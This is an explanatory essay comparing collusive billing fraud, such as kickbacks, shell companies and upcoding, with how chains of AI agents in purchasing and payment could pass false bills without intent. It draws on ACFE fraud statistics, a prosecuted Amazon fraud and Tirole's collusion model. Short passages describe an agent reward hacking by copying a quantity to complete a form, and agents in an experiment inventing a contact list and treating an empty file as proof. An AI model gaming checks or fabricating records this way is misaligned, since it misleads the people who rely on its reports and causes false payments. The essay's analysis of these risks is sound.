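# What collusive billing fraud suggests about failures in chains of AI agents

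## What are collusive billing fraud and agent chains?

Collusive billing fraud is fraud in which two or more people knowingly work together to defeat an organisation's rules or checks and make it pay a false, inflated or duplicate bill. One person can commit billing fraud alone, but collusion is a particular problem because organisations protect their payments mainly by having one person check another, and that protection fails when the two are partners.

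An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to complete a task, such as reading an emailed invoice and entering it in the accounts. An agent chain is a workflow in which each agent acts on what earlier agents produced. Such a chain can approve a false bill at every check and pay it, even though no person or agent in it meant to. This is a collusion-like outcome, meaning a result that collusion would produce but that happens without agreement or intent.

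### One bill, from request to reconciliation

Suppose a company's maintenance department needs 100 units of a spare part. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US Congress's audit office, divides a purchase into five steps: authorising the order, receiving and accepting the goods, receiving the invoice, approving payment, and paying. A request comes before these steps, and a reconciliation comes after them.

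The department files its request. A purchasing officer approves it and sends the supplier a purchase order for 100 units at $100 each, $10,000 in all. The supplier ships only 80. A receiving clerk enters a quantity in the receiving record. The supplier then sends an invoice for 100 units. A clerk in accounts payable, the office that handles the company's bills, checks the invoice against the other papers. A manager approves it, and the treasurer's office sends the money. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the books by comparing two sets of records, such as the company's ledger and its bank statement, and explaining any difference.

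Many people handle one bill because the company uses segregation of duties, dividing the transaction so that no one party can start, approve and record it alone. Under GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook for US federal agencies, managers should separate authority, custody and accounting. Here the purchasing officer has authority, the receiving clerk has custody of the goods, and accounts payable does the accounting. According to the same standards, this division cannot fully stop managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together.

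The most important check on this bill is the three-way match, in which the company pays only if the bill agrees with the purchase order and the record of goods received. GAO's 2000 guide describes the paper version, in which staff compared the description, quantity, quality and unit price of each item across the three documents and reduced the invoice to what the agency had accepted. Software now does most of this. *Two, Three, and Four Way Matching* (2011), from the Research Foundation of State University of New York, describes a procedure in which an invoice outside the permitted tolerances goes on hold until someone resolves the discrepancy or releases the hold manually.

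For quantities, the rule comes down to two tests:

- billed ≤ ordered
- billed ≤ received

If the receiving clerk entered 80, the invoice passes the first test (100 ≤ 100) but fails the second (100 > 80), so the company stops the bill and pays $8,000. If the clerk entered 100, the invoice passes both tests and the company pays $2,000 for goods it never got.

The order and the invoice agree with each other in both cases. The order records what the company wanted, and the invoice records what the supplier claims. Only the receiving record is based on the goods themselves. If someone copies the received quantity from the order, the two will always match and the second test will repeat the first, so the company is running a two-way match even though it has three documents on file.

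Some buyers guard against this. The New York State Comptroller's *Section Overview and Policies* requires state agencies to practise "blind receiving" whenever possible, which means giving the receiver the order with the quantities removed so that they have to count. According to the guidance, staff often send the receiver the invoice instead and ask whether everything on it arrived. A receiver who can see the expected number has no need to count.

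Blind receiving and the three-way match are preventive controls, which are meant to stop false transactions before they happen. Reconciliation is a detective control, which is meant to find false transactions after they have entered the system. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. A bank reconciliation would not reveal the missing 20 units, because the ledger and the bank statement both show $10,000 going to a real supplier. A stockroom count would reveal the shortage, and so might a tip from an employee, customer, supplier or anyone else who suspects wrongdoing.

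### Three ways the record can come to show 100

In the simplest case of collusion, the supplier's sales manager pays the receiving clerk $500 to enter 100 units when both know that 80 arrived. The supplier clears $1,500 on the delivery. The company's duties are still segregated on paper, and accounts payable does its job correctly with a false number. A kickback is a related scheme in which a supplier secretly pays someone to steer business to it or approve its bills.

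A clerk may instead be only careless. The pallet arrives wrapped, the paperwork shows 100, and the clerk signs without opening it. Procedures sometimes make this possible. According to the North Carolina Office of the State Controller's *Receiving Document Form*, some agencies may accept a copy of the purchase order or packing slip, signed by the receiver, as proof of receipt. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international rule on auditors and fraud, intent separates fraud from error, and fraud also requires deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. The clerk's entry is therefore an error. If the supplier knew it had shipped only 80, it committed fraud alone. If its billing office invoiced from the order without knowing about the shortage, both the supplier and the clerk made honest mistakes.

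In the last case an agent keeps the receiving record. The carrier notifies it that the delivery has arrived but gives no count. The form requires a quantity, so the agent copies 100 from the purchase order. This example is hypothetical, but ordinary purchasing software already offers people the same shortcut. Premier's *Handling Receipts* (2022) documents a system in which the user can click "Yes" to receive everything on an order, and the software fills in each received quantity with the amount still due. For users set up for blind receiving, the quantities start at zero instead. Organisations have also proposed assuming delivery as policy. GAO's *Payment Processing* (1997) reviewed a US Department of Energy plan for "negative confirmation" of receipt on purchases under $25,000. GAO judged that the plan raised the risk of overpaying, but that this was acceptable if the department could be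 reasonably sure of recovering overpayments.

All three cases cost the company $2,000. On a single bill, the careless clerk and the agent are hard to tell apart, and the auditing standard's test of intent would classify both as error. But over many bills, a careless clerk counts some deliveries and accepts others without counting, so a supplier cannot rely on the lapse, while a bribed clerk enters the false figure every time. An agent that fills gaps from the purchase order may be as consistent as the bribed clerk, and a supplier who noticed could exploit it without paying or even contacting anyone. Such losses could recur as regularly as those from collusion, which is why the outcome has its own name.

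In medical billing, the false entry is often a code rather than a quantity. Upcoding means billing care under a code that pays more than the care or the patient's condition justifies. Here too, whoever checks the bill depends on a record that somebody else wrote.

### The same bill in a chain of agents

The information a chain passes to an agent limits what that agent can check. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes one design from the software company SAP. A planning model draws up a graph of which agents to call and in what order. Before each call, a small language model writes that agent's instructions from the task and the results so far. A later agent may therefore work from identifiers, summaries or partial findings that earlier agents produced, without seeing the original document. The researchers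 tested the design in a simulation with up to 200 mock agents, covering functions such as finance and procurement, so the paper is better evidence of how such a chain is structured than of how a live one performs.

Here is the 80-unit delivery in a chain of this general kind, with one agent for each step.

| Agent | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | The department's request | Orders 100 units at $100 |
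| Receiving | The order, and a delivery notice without a count | Enters 100 as received |
| Invoice | The supplier's invoice | Records a bill for 100 units, $10,000 |
| Matching | Ordered 100, received 100, billed 100 | Reports a full match |
| Approval | A matched bill from a known supplier | Approves it |
| Payment | An approved bill and the supplier's bank details | Pays $10,000 |
| Reconciliation | A ledger and a bank statement that both show $10,000 | Finds no difference |

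Only the receiving agent has any sign that nobody counted. The matching agent cannot tell whether the 100 was counted or copied, because the record has a field for the quantity but none for its source. From that point on, every agent performs its task correctly. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, starts from the same premise, that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable.

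The institute's example comes from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they tried to recover it even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. The empty file, like the copied 100 in the purchasing case, led the other agents to treat one agent's guess as a record.

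### Which steps companies already give to agents

Few companies run the whole cycle this way yet. A survey by the Institute of Financial Operations & Leadership and the software company SAP Concur (IFOL, 2026) found that 19% of organisations use AI in accounts payable and another 30% plan to within a year. Among the users, 58% apply it to capturing invoice data, 49% to matching and approvals, and 40% to detecting duplicates or fraud. So roughly one organisation in eleven uses AI for matching and approvals, and the survey's "AI" category includes more than agents. Some 77% of organisations still type invoices into their accounting systems by hand. The vendor Ottimate surveyed 225 finance leaders at mid-sized companies in September 2025 and found that 4% had automated everything from invoice to payment, according to International Finance.

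However, products now cover nearly every step. PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) reports that Procurify added three more agents in July to complete what the vendor calls a fully agentic platform. The same month, Payouts.com launched agents that read invoices, match them to purchase orders, pay and reconcile (Bacudo, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, 2026). In October, the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a first live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' own websites (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026).

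Agents have also begun to handle bills that fail a check. Forrester's *Top agentic AI use cases for AP automation in 2026* describes agents that match invoices against partial deliveries, propose fixes for problem invoices based on how staff settled earlier ones, and send people only the ambiguous cases. In the case of the 80-unit bill, an agent may be the first to handle the mismatch even if the receiving record correctly shows 80.

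The count at the loading dock is the exception because it is still a physical act. Every later agent depends on what a person or device entered there.

It is harder to establish how often a person still looks at the bill. The Payouts.com agents ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, but a bill that matches its order and receipt is unlikely to trigger this unless the amount is large. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public workflow templates for n8n, a tool for connecting AI models to other software, and found that human approval gates were relatively uncommon. However, those templates serve many purposes besides finance, and a company may add its own approvals before using one.

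### How far the comparison holds

Human fraud is relevant to agent chains because a purchasing chain built from agents divides the work as an office does, into ordering, receiving, matching and paying, and keeps the same checks. Whether people or agents do the matching, it works only if the receiving figure comes from a source other than the order or the invoice. Past frauds show where people broke that independence, so they are a reasonable guide to which entries in an agent chain need protection. GAO observes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. That advantage applies to comparing the order, receiving and invoice figures, but it doesn't help establish whether any one of them is true.

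The comparison weakens most obviously on motive. Auditors look for an incentive or pressure to commit fraud, an opportunity, and an attitude or rationalisation that excuses it. The receiving agent plainly has the opportunity, but it doesn't take $500. The nearest thing to an incentive may be reward hacking, which is passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. If training or testing rewards a completed form, the agent can earn that reward by filling in 100.

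The two cases also differ in secrecy. A bribed clerk hides what happened, and the auditing standard warns that procedures that work well against error may not work against fraud. An agent that copies a figure has no such reason to hide what it did. If the company keeps logs, they may show that the 100 came from the purchase order, which should make the failure easier to find once somebody thinks to look.

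Two agents built on the same model, however, are predisposed to share blind spots and so are less able to correct each other, as Gradient Institute points out. Their errors can be correlated, meaning that both agents make errors on the same items more often than chance would produce. A receiving clerk and an accounts payable clerk, by contrast, have different habits and usually miss different things. A company can also lose the division of work altogether. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse a company's separate controls into a single identity, much like letting one employee order the goods, sign for them and pay the bill.

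## What forms does collusive billing fraud take, and which parts need intent?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, sorts workplace fraud with a chart called the Fraud Tree. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of investigated cases, the tree has three main branches: asset misappropriation (an employee stealing or misusing the employer's resources), corruption, and financial statement fraud. Billing schemes come under asset misappropriation, while kickbacks and bid rigging come under corruption. About a third of the cases in the study belong to both branches.

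ACFE defines collusion separately, not as a branch of its fraud classification, as the "agreement or consent of two or more parties" to commit a fraud against an organisation. Consent requires less than agreement, so under this definition a manager who recognises a colleague's false invoice and signs it anyway may have colluded, even if the two never discussed it.

The tree leaves out accidents because ACFE defines occupational fraud as the deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment. That definition excludes both the clerk who signed for 100 spare parts without counting them and the agent that copied the number 100 from the purchase order.

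### Billing schemes

The tree lists three kinds of billing scheme: shell companies, "non-accomplice vendors" (genuine suppliers who know nothing of the fraud) and personal purchases.

A shell company is a fictitious business that an employee sets up to bill the employer. It is often little more than a post office box and a bank account, according to AGA's *Billing Schemes*, guidance from an association of government accountants. Joseph Wells, who founded ACFE, described one case in the Journal of Accountancy. A writer at an advertising agency registered a business name for $35, opened a bank account and printed invoices at home. His girlfriend, who worked in the accounting department, created a supplier file with phony documents. She told him to bill $4,900 at a time because the agency rarely scrutinised invoices under $5,000, and she slipped his invoices into a stack of much larger ones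 awaiting approval. The couple took almost $700,000 in two years. Both knew what they were doing, but the scheme could work without the approver knowing.

Wells also describes a pass-through scheme, in which the shell company buys real goods and resells them to the employer at a markup. A three-way match done honestly would not stop this, because the goods arrive in full and the order, receiving record and invoice all agree. The deception concerns who owns the supplier and why the price is so high.

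A non-accomplice vendor typically appears in a pay-and-return scheme. An employee deliberately overpays a genuine supplier, which acts honestly, then asks for the excess back and intercepts the refund. The *Checklist of Inherent Scheme Structure*, an aid for fraud auditors, counts a real business as "complicit" only if it is knowingly involved in the scheme.

Personal purchases are even simpler. An employee orders things for private use and has the company pay. According to Nonprofit Accounting Basics, these employees either approve the invoices themselves or rely on inattentive supervisors.

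### Corruption schemes

ACFE defines corruption as an employee's misuse of influence over a business transaction, in violation of their duty to the employer, to gain a direct or indirect benefit. In an invoice kickback, a vendor pays an employee to get an inflated or fictitious bill approved. In a purchasing scheme, which ACFE classifies as a conflict of interest, an employee has the company buy from a supplier in which the employee holds a hidden stake.

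Bid rigging happens earlier, when the company chooses a supplier. An ACFE list of fraud risks includes narrowing a contract's specifications, advertising it in obscure publications or during a holiday, and accepting late proposals. Invoices under a rigged contract can match the agreed price exactly, because that price already includes the overcharge. Checking them against the contract would not reveal it.

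Kickbacks need at least two people who know. An employee who secretly owns the supplier can run a purchasing scheme alone.

### Medical billing

Medical billing fraud falls mostly outside the tree, because the victim is usually an insurer or a government programme rather than the fraudster's employer. ACFE covers it in a separate chapter of its *Fraud Examiners Manual* (2026).

Upcoding can exaggerate either the patient's illness or the treatment. A provider may also bill for services that nobody gave, sometimes with falsified records to show that they were delivered. Unbundling means splitting one service into several bills. CMS's *Common Types of Health Care Fraud*, a fact sheet from the US agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, gives the example of a laboratory that receives an order for a panel of blood tests. The rules require one bill for the panel at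 a reduced price, but the laboratory can collect more by billing the tests separately. It may have performed every test it billed for. With paid referrals, in which a provider pays someone for sending patients, even the bill may be accurate.

Authorities classify some of these acts according to intent. Medicare Learning Network's *Medicare Fraud & Abuse* (2017), a booklet for people who bill Medicare, counts it as fraud to knowingly bill for a more complex service than the provider gave. Another edition from the Medicare Learning Network lists upcoding and unbundling as examples of abuse, which does not require intent, and says that whether an act is abuse or fraud depends on the facts, including intent and knowledge.

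The Medicare Learning Network warns that trying to collect on a false claim is illegal if the biller knew or should have known that it was false. A clinic that never checks its codes could therefore be breaking the law even if nobody there knew the codes were wrong.

### Four parts of a scheme

Most of these schemes combine a false document, a second party who lets it pass, a payoff and some concealment. The table gives a typical version of each.

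| Scheme | False document | Who lets it pass | Payoff | Concealment | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell company | Invoice from a fictitious supplier | An approver, possibly deceived | Payment to the shell's account | Forged supplier file | The employee behind the shell |
| Pay-and-return | Duplicate or inflated payment request | An approver and a genuine supplier, both possibly deceived | The refund | Refund kept off the books | The employee |
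| Personal purchase | Private order presented as a business cost | An approver, possibly inattentive | The goods | Misleading description | The employee |
| Invoice kickback | Inflated or fictitious invoice | The bribed employee | A share of the overcharge | Secret payment outside the company's books | Supplier and employee |
| Purchasing scheme | Supplier record that omits the owner | The employee with the hidden stake | The supplier's profit | Hidden ownership | The employee |
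| Bid rigging | Slanted specification or sham bid | Whoever runs the tender, or rival bidders | An overpriced contract | Appearance of competition | At least two parties |
| Upcoding | Claim with a code that pays too much | The insurer's claims check | A higher fee | Patient record written to fit the code | The biller, if it is fraud |
| Services not given | Claim for care nobody provided | The insurer's claims check | The whole fee | Falsified treatment record | The biller, if it is fraud |
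| Unbundling | Several claims for one service | The insurer's claims check | The extra fees | Claims that look unrelated | The biller, if it is fraud |
| Paid referral | Possibly none | The person who refers the patient | A payment for each referral | Payment disguised as ordinary business | Payer and recipient |

Fraud requires someone to know that the document is false, but that person need not be the one who entered or approved it. Besides invoices, fraudsters also forge requisitions, purchase orders and receiving reports, according to a guide from ACFE. If one person can supply all the documents in a three-way match, the match only checks that person's documents against each other.

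Billing fraud counts as collusion only if the second party knows about it. The false bill can get paid without that knowledge, as it did when the receiving clerk was careless rather than bribed.

The payoff consists of an overpayment to the supplier and a kickback. The overpayment can happen without anyone noticing, but the kickback requires a payer and a recipient who both understand what it is for. Deliberate concealment also requires knowledge. It is very common in human fraud, where ACFE's investigators found it in all but 11% of their cases.

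The next table sets out what might play each part in a chain of AI agents. The last column contains hypotheses to be tested.

| Part | Does someone have to know? | Possible counterpart in an agent chain (hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| False document | For fraud, yes. For a false payment, no. | An agent fills a gap with a guess or a copied figure, and later agents treat it as a record. |
| Second party who lets it pass | Only for collusion. | A checking agent sees only what the earlier agent wrote, or makes the same mistakes. |
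| Payoff | For a kickback, yes. For an overpayment, no. | Training or testing rewards completed forms and approved bills, whether or not they are true. |
| Concealment | For deliberate hiding, yes. For a missing trace, no. | A summary or a form drops the source of the figure. |

The payoff row is the most speculative. A chain could pay a false bill even if its training had never rewarded that, so the payoff may not need a counterpart. The counterparts for the false document and the second party matter more, because a false bill cannot get through a chain with working checks without some form of both.

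### A prosecuted case with unwitting links

Some of the people involved in a fraud at Amazon knew about it, and others apparently did not. Kayricka Wortham was an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, from about August 2020 to March 2022. She supervised other staff and could approve new suppliers and the payment of their invoices.

*Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, 2023) describes the method. Wortham gave "unknowing subordinates" the details of fake suppliers to enter in Amazon's vendor system, then approved the suppliers herself. She and her accomplices submitted invoices for goods and services that nobody had provided, she approved the invoices, and Amazon paid out about $9.4 million.

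The accomplices who did know held useful positions:

- Brittany Hudson, Wortham's partner, owned a business that delivered packages for Amazon, and submitted fake invoices with her.
- Demetrius Hines worked in loss prevention. According to *Former Amazon employees plead guilty to $10 million fraud* (2022), from the same prosecutors, his job included monitoring security risks. He supplied stolen identities that served as contacts for the fake suppliers.
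- Laquettia Blanchard, a senior human resources assistant, provided names of relatives and associates.
- Jamar James, an operations manager at another Amazon site, allegedly approved fake suppliers and invoices, and went on doing so after Wortham left the company.

JaQuan Frazier, who sold Hines the stolen information, pleaded guilty to misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a felony and helping to conceal it. This offense falls between full partnership in a crime and innocence. It would not apply to the subordinates if they knew nothing, as prosecutors maintain.

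Prosecutors repeated the phrase "unknowing subordinates" in *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes* (2026), after Hudson's trial. Neither Wortham's guilty plea nor the verdict against Hudson required establishing what the subordinates knew, but the prosecutors' account fits how the scheme worked. Wortham needed someone to enter the suppliers, and an ordinary instruction to people who reported to her was enough. Having one employee enter each supplier and another approve it also made duties appear segregated. An AI agent that entered whatever details a manager sent would have worked equally well for her.

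A knowing accomplice with the same authority as Wortham, as James allegedly was, could keep the scheme going without her. The subordinates' help depended on Wortham being there to instruct them and approve what they entered. Prosecutors date the fraud up to June 2022, about three months after she left.

Hudson represented herself at trial. She told the jury that the case was about "internal corporate approvals" and what the government wanted them to infer from those approvals (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The jurors convicted her on all 30 counts in under two hours. A judge later sentenced her to 16 years and three months, according to Fox Business' *Atlanta woman who ripped off Amazon for nearly $10M*.

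Her argument had some merit, because an approval alone doesn't prove what the approver knew. The prosecution had evidence from outside the approval system, including proceeds in accounts the defendants controlled and a text in which Wortham discussed taking more money so the couple could get a swimming pool. Investigators of an agent chain would have the approvals and perhaps detailed logs, but no personal spending to help explain the approvals.

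### Tirole's model of bought silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled when a supervisor and the person they supervise will work together against their employer. His central point is that such coalitions can greatly affect an organisation's efficiency because they may reduce both supervision and communication.

The model has a principal who owns the business, a supervisor, and a worker whom economists call "the agent" (here "the worker", to avoid confusion with AI agents). It runs as follows:

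1. The worker learns how productive they are on the job and chooses how much effort to make. The principal sees only the output, which depends on both.
2. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the worker's productivity and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it.
3. If the job was easy, the worker does better when the supervisor claims to have learned nothing, because the principal then cannot tell ease from effort and has to pay more.
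4. The worker can therefore offer the supervisor a side payment to keep quiet.

A simplified version fits the 80-unit delivery from the first section. The receiving clerk is the supervisor and the supplier is the worker. Suppose the clerk has a photograph proving that only 80 units came. The company pays $8,000 if it sees the photograph and $10,000 if the clerk reports no evidence of a shortage. Let

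- *R* be what silence is worth to the supplier, here $10,000 − $8,000 = $2,000
- *w* be the reward the company pays the clerk for producing the proof
- *b* be the bribe
- *k* be the fraction of the bribe's value left to the clerk after the risk and trouble of taking it secretly.

The supplier gains from any bribe smaller than *R*. The clerk gains from any bribe for which *kb* is greater than *w*. A bribe that suits both exists only if

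*w* < *kR*

If the company pays clerks nothing for reporting shortages, *w* is zero and the $500 bribe works. If *k* is 0.8, the company has to offer at least 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600 to make the clerk's silence too expensive for the supplier.

The company can do this by rewarding disclosure, which raises *w*. It can also lower *R*, for instance by holding back part of each payment until the stockroom has counted the goods. Or it can lower *k* by making secret payments riskier, with rules on gifts and investigations of staff who seem to live beyond their pay.

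Rewarding supervisors for evidence has drawbacks. The supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk, so pay that depends on the luck of finding evidence has to be higher on average to keep the supervisor in the job. A clerk who earns $1,600 for every proven shortage also has a reason to create one by removing 20 units before taking the photograph. The model excludes this by assuming that nobody can forge proof, but a real receiving record is often just a number somebody typed.

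In Tirole's model, the supervisor hides evidence already found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second type, in which the supervisor is paid in advance not to monitor. A clerk paid never to open a pallet has no evidence to hide, and the clerk's records look the same as those of a careless one. The paper shows that the principal can disregard advance deals when supervision is likely to yield information at low cost. When supervision is costly, the principal may have to guard against both types.

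*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and line workers, provided that the collusion harms the organisation as a whole and involves asymmetric information, where some parties know things that others do not. The argument concerns productivity in large bureaucracies. Applying it to payment approval would be risky, because Wortham's wide authority there let her pay her own fake suppliers.

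### When neither party wants money

Tirole's inequality assumes that the supervisor compares a reward with a bribe. An AI agent that checks receipts has no use for either, so raising the reward, *w*, will not make it disclose more. Developers could reward it in training for finding shortages. This might change its behaviour, but it works differently from paying a clerk and could equally teach the agent to report shortages that do not exist.

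The model also assumes a deal, in which two people have to find each other, agree on a price and trust each other to keep quiet. The company can interfere at each step. If two agents pass a false bill because one copied a figure and the other trusted it, they never made a deal, so gift rules and checks on private spending can't catch the error.

The assumption about evidence may matter most. In Tirole's model, the supervisor has proof and withholds it, so the principal has to make disclosure worthwhile. In the purchasing chain, the matching agent has no proof of a shortage. Rewarding disclosure wouldn't help because nobody collected the evidence, so the company would have to pay for a count instead. The closest human case is the clerk who took money not to look, although the agent failed to look without being bribed.

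Lowering *R* still limits the loss on each bill, but it may not make a false bill less likely. This leads to a prediction that billing data could test. If people are colluding for money, false bills should cluster where people gain most from staying silent or where scrutiny is weakest, like the $4,900 invoices at the advertising agency. If agents are instead filling gaps, false bills should cluster where information is missing, whatever the amount.

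## What do the case statistics say about collusion?

Tirole's model explains when collusion pays, but not how often people collude or how much it costs. The largest body of evidence on both is ACFE's survey of certified fraud examiners, which runs every two years. For the 2026 edition, ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. These cases came from 143 countries and territories and caused losses of more than $3.4 billion in total.

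### Larger groups took money faster

About half of the cases involved collusion, and the typical loss rose steeply with the number of people.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
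| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million | 12 months | $27,000 |

The ranges of losses overlap a good deal. A quarter of the people who acted alone cost their employers at least $250,000, twice the median loss for pairs.

The median time from the start of a fraud to its detection is the same in all three groups. Collusion apparently did not delay detection in these cases, even though partners can vouch for each other's false records. A loss is the amount taken per month multiplied by the number of months, so if the durations are equal, the whole sixfold gap between the smallest and largest median losses comes from how much was taken each month.

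The pattern for rank is different. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss 9.5 times that of frauds by ordinary employees ($475,000 against $50,000). Owners and executives took money about 3.3 times as fast, and their frauds also lasted about 2.9 times as long (23 months against 8).

The monthly figures add no new evidence, because for these groups they are the median loss divided by the median duration. The durations are also rough, since a year is a natural round answer for an examiner to give. Groups with the same median duration can still differ in how long their longest frauds lasted.

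ACFE suggests that larger groups took money faster because people working together are better able to get around controls. They may also have taken more because there were more people stealing. The median loss of $125,000 for two people works out at $62,500 each, not much more than the $55,000 for someone acting alone. The $324,000 median for larger groups works out at $108,000 each for three people but $54,000 each for six, and the published figures don't give the size of those groups. The medians therefore don't show that collusion made each participant more effective.

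Individual cases vary widely. The couple who defrauded the advertising agency took about $29,000 a month, which is more than a typical group of three or more people takes.

If partners can hide each other's work, the equal durations also need an explanation. One possible explanation is that each extra participant is another person who might talk or arouse suspicion, and tips exposed more of these frauds than any other method. Another is that a loss of $27,000 a month is easier to notice than one of $4,600. Either could offset the advantage of having a partner inside the controls.

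### Billing cases and accomplices

Billing schemes appeared in 508 cases, or 21% of the total. Their median loss was $90,000, and they lasted 14 months, two months longer than the typical fraud. They were more common in organisations with fewer than 100 employees (28% of cases) than in larger ones (18%). Small organisations have fewer people to divide a transaction between.

ACFE does not report collusive billing separately. It names four kinds of fraud in which most cases (52% to 62%) had several perpetrators: corruption, financial statement fraud, theft of assets other than cash, and register disbursements, such as false refunds at a till. Billing is not on the list, which implies that at most half of the billing cases, or about 250, involved collusion. The share could still be large, since it was 49% across all frauds.

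The classification makes collusive billing harder to count, because a false invoice that an employee approves in return for a bribe may appear under billing, corruption, or both. Among perpetrators who worked in purchasing departments, 83% of cases involved corruption and 30% involved billing, so at least 13% involved both. This overlap is the most likely place to find bribed employees approving inflated bills, but the study does not give its losses or number of participants.

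Across all types of fraud, other employees made up 48% of accomplices, vendors 29%, customers 11% and others 12%. Median losses were higher when customers ($372,000) or vendors ($240,000) took part than when other employees did ($200,000). Vendors are particularly useful accomplices in billing fraud because a vendor and a receiving clerk can together defeat the three-way match.

### Which weaknesses the examiners blamed

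In the survey, examiners identified the primary weakness that contributed to each fraud. They most often chose a lack of internal controls (33%), followed by an override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). Only 4% chose a lack of independent checks or audits.

Collusion was not one of the answers, although ACFE mentions it elsewhere in the study, along with override and human error, as a reason well-designed controls fail. Suppose an examiner finds that a receiving clerk and a supplier agreed on a false count. The company had a control and nobody with authority set it aside, so none of the main answers fits well. The examiner might choose override, independent checks or "other", so the survey cannot show how often collusion defeated an otherwise sound segregation of duties.

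ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* comes closer, because it separates the answers by number of perpetrators. Examiners blamed missing controls in 37% of solo cases and 27% of collusive ones. They blamed override of controls in 16% of solo cases and 20% of collusive ones, and a poor "tone at the top" (the example senior managers set) in 5% and 14%. These figures fit the idea that people acting alone exploit gaps, while people who collude more often face existing controls. But the difference between solo and collusive cases was only four percentage points for override and nine for tone, so bad leadership may have mattered more to these groups than any technique for getting around controls.

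### Which patterns last

Four earlier editions allow a comparison over eight years: ACFE's *Report to the Nations* for 2018 and 2020, *Occupational Fraud 2022* and *Occupational Fraud 2024*.

| Edition | Acted alone | Median loss, one person | Two people | Three or more | Three or more ÷ one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 52% | $74,000 | $150,000 | $339,000 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 49% | $90,000 | $105,000 | $350,000 | 3.9 |
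| 2022 | 42% | $57,000 | $145,000 | $219,000 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 46% | $75,000 | $135,000 | $329,000 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 51% | $55,000 | $125,000 | $324,000 | 5.9 |

Losses rise with the number of perpetrators in every edition, but by varying amounts. In 2020, pairs cost their employers only $15,000 more than people acting alone. The 2026 ratio of 5.9 is the highest of the five, mainly because solo losses fell from 2024 while the loss for groups of three or more barely changed.

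The median durations were also equal in the 2022 edition, but they differed slightly in 2020 (14, 14 and 15 months) and 2024 (12, 12 and 14 months). Frauds by the largest groups therefore lasted at most two months longer than frauds by people acting alone. That is too little to explain a loss four times as large, so most of the gap in all four editions from 2020 to 2026 comes from larger groups causing losses faster.

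Collusion shows no lasting upward trend. The share of cases with more than one perpetrator rose from 42% in 2012 to 58% in 2022, then fell to 49% in 2026. Some of this change may reflect who answered the survey. The United States and Canada, where collusion is relatively uncommon, accounted for 38% of cases in 2024 and 43% in 2026.

The reported control weaknesses have changed little between editions. Missing controls accounted for 30% to 33% of cases in the 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2026 editions, override of controls for 18% or 19%, and a lack of management review for 18% in all four. Billing schemes have also made up a steady 20% to 22% of cases since 2020, with a median loss of $90,000 to $100,000, but their median duration fell from 24 months in the 2020 edition to 18 in the next two and 14 in 2026. Organisations seem to be finding these schemes sooner, though the figures cover only detected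 schemes.

### Rank, region and the choice of cases

Owners and executives collude more often than other fraudsters, and they cause larger losses. In the 2018 edition, ACFE found collusion in 66% of frauds by owners and executives and in 45% of frauds by everyone else. Owners and executives accounted for 19% of all cases. Those shares imply that they accounted for about 26% of the collusive frauds but only 13% of the solo ones. Their median loss was $850,000, compared with $100,000 for everyone else.

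Some of the gap between solo and collusive losses is therefore due to differences in rank. Rank probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because about three-quarters of the collusive frauds still had a main perpetrator below executive rank, and a median reflects the middle case rather than the largest ones. To settle the question, we would need to compare solo and collusive frauds within each rank, but the 2026 tables list rank and number of perpetrators separately. The 2018 edition made a similar comparison for length of service and found that longer-serving fraudsters caused larger losses at every rank.

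Industry probably also widens the gap. The five industries with the most collusion in 2026, led by manufacturing at 63%, all had median losses at or above the overall median of $104,000. Region has the opposite effect. Collusion was most common in sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, where median losses were $97,000 and $100,000. It was least common in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada, where median losses were $150,000 and $110,000.

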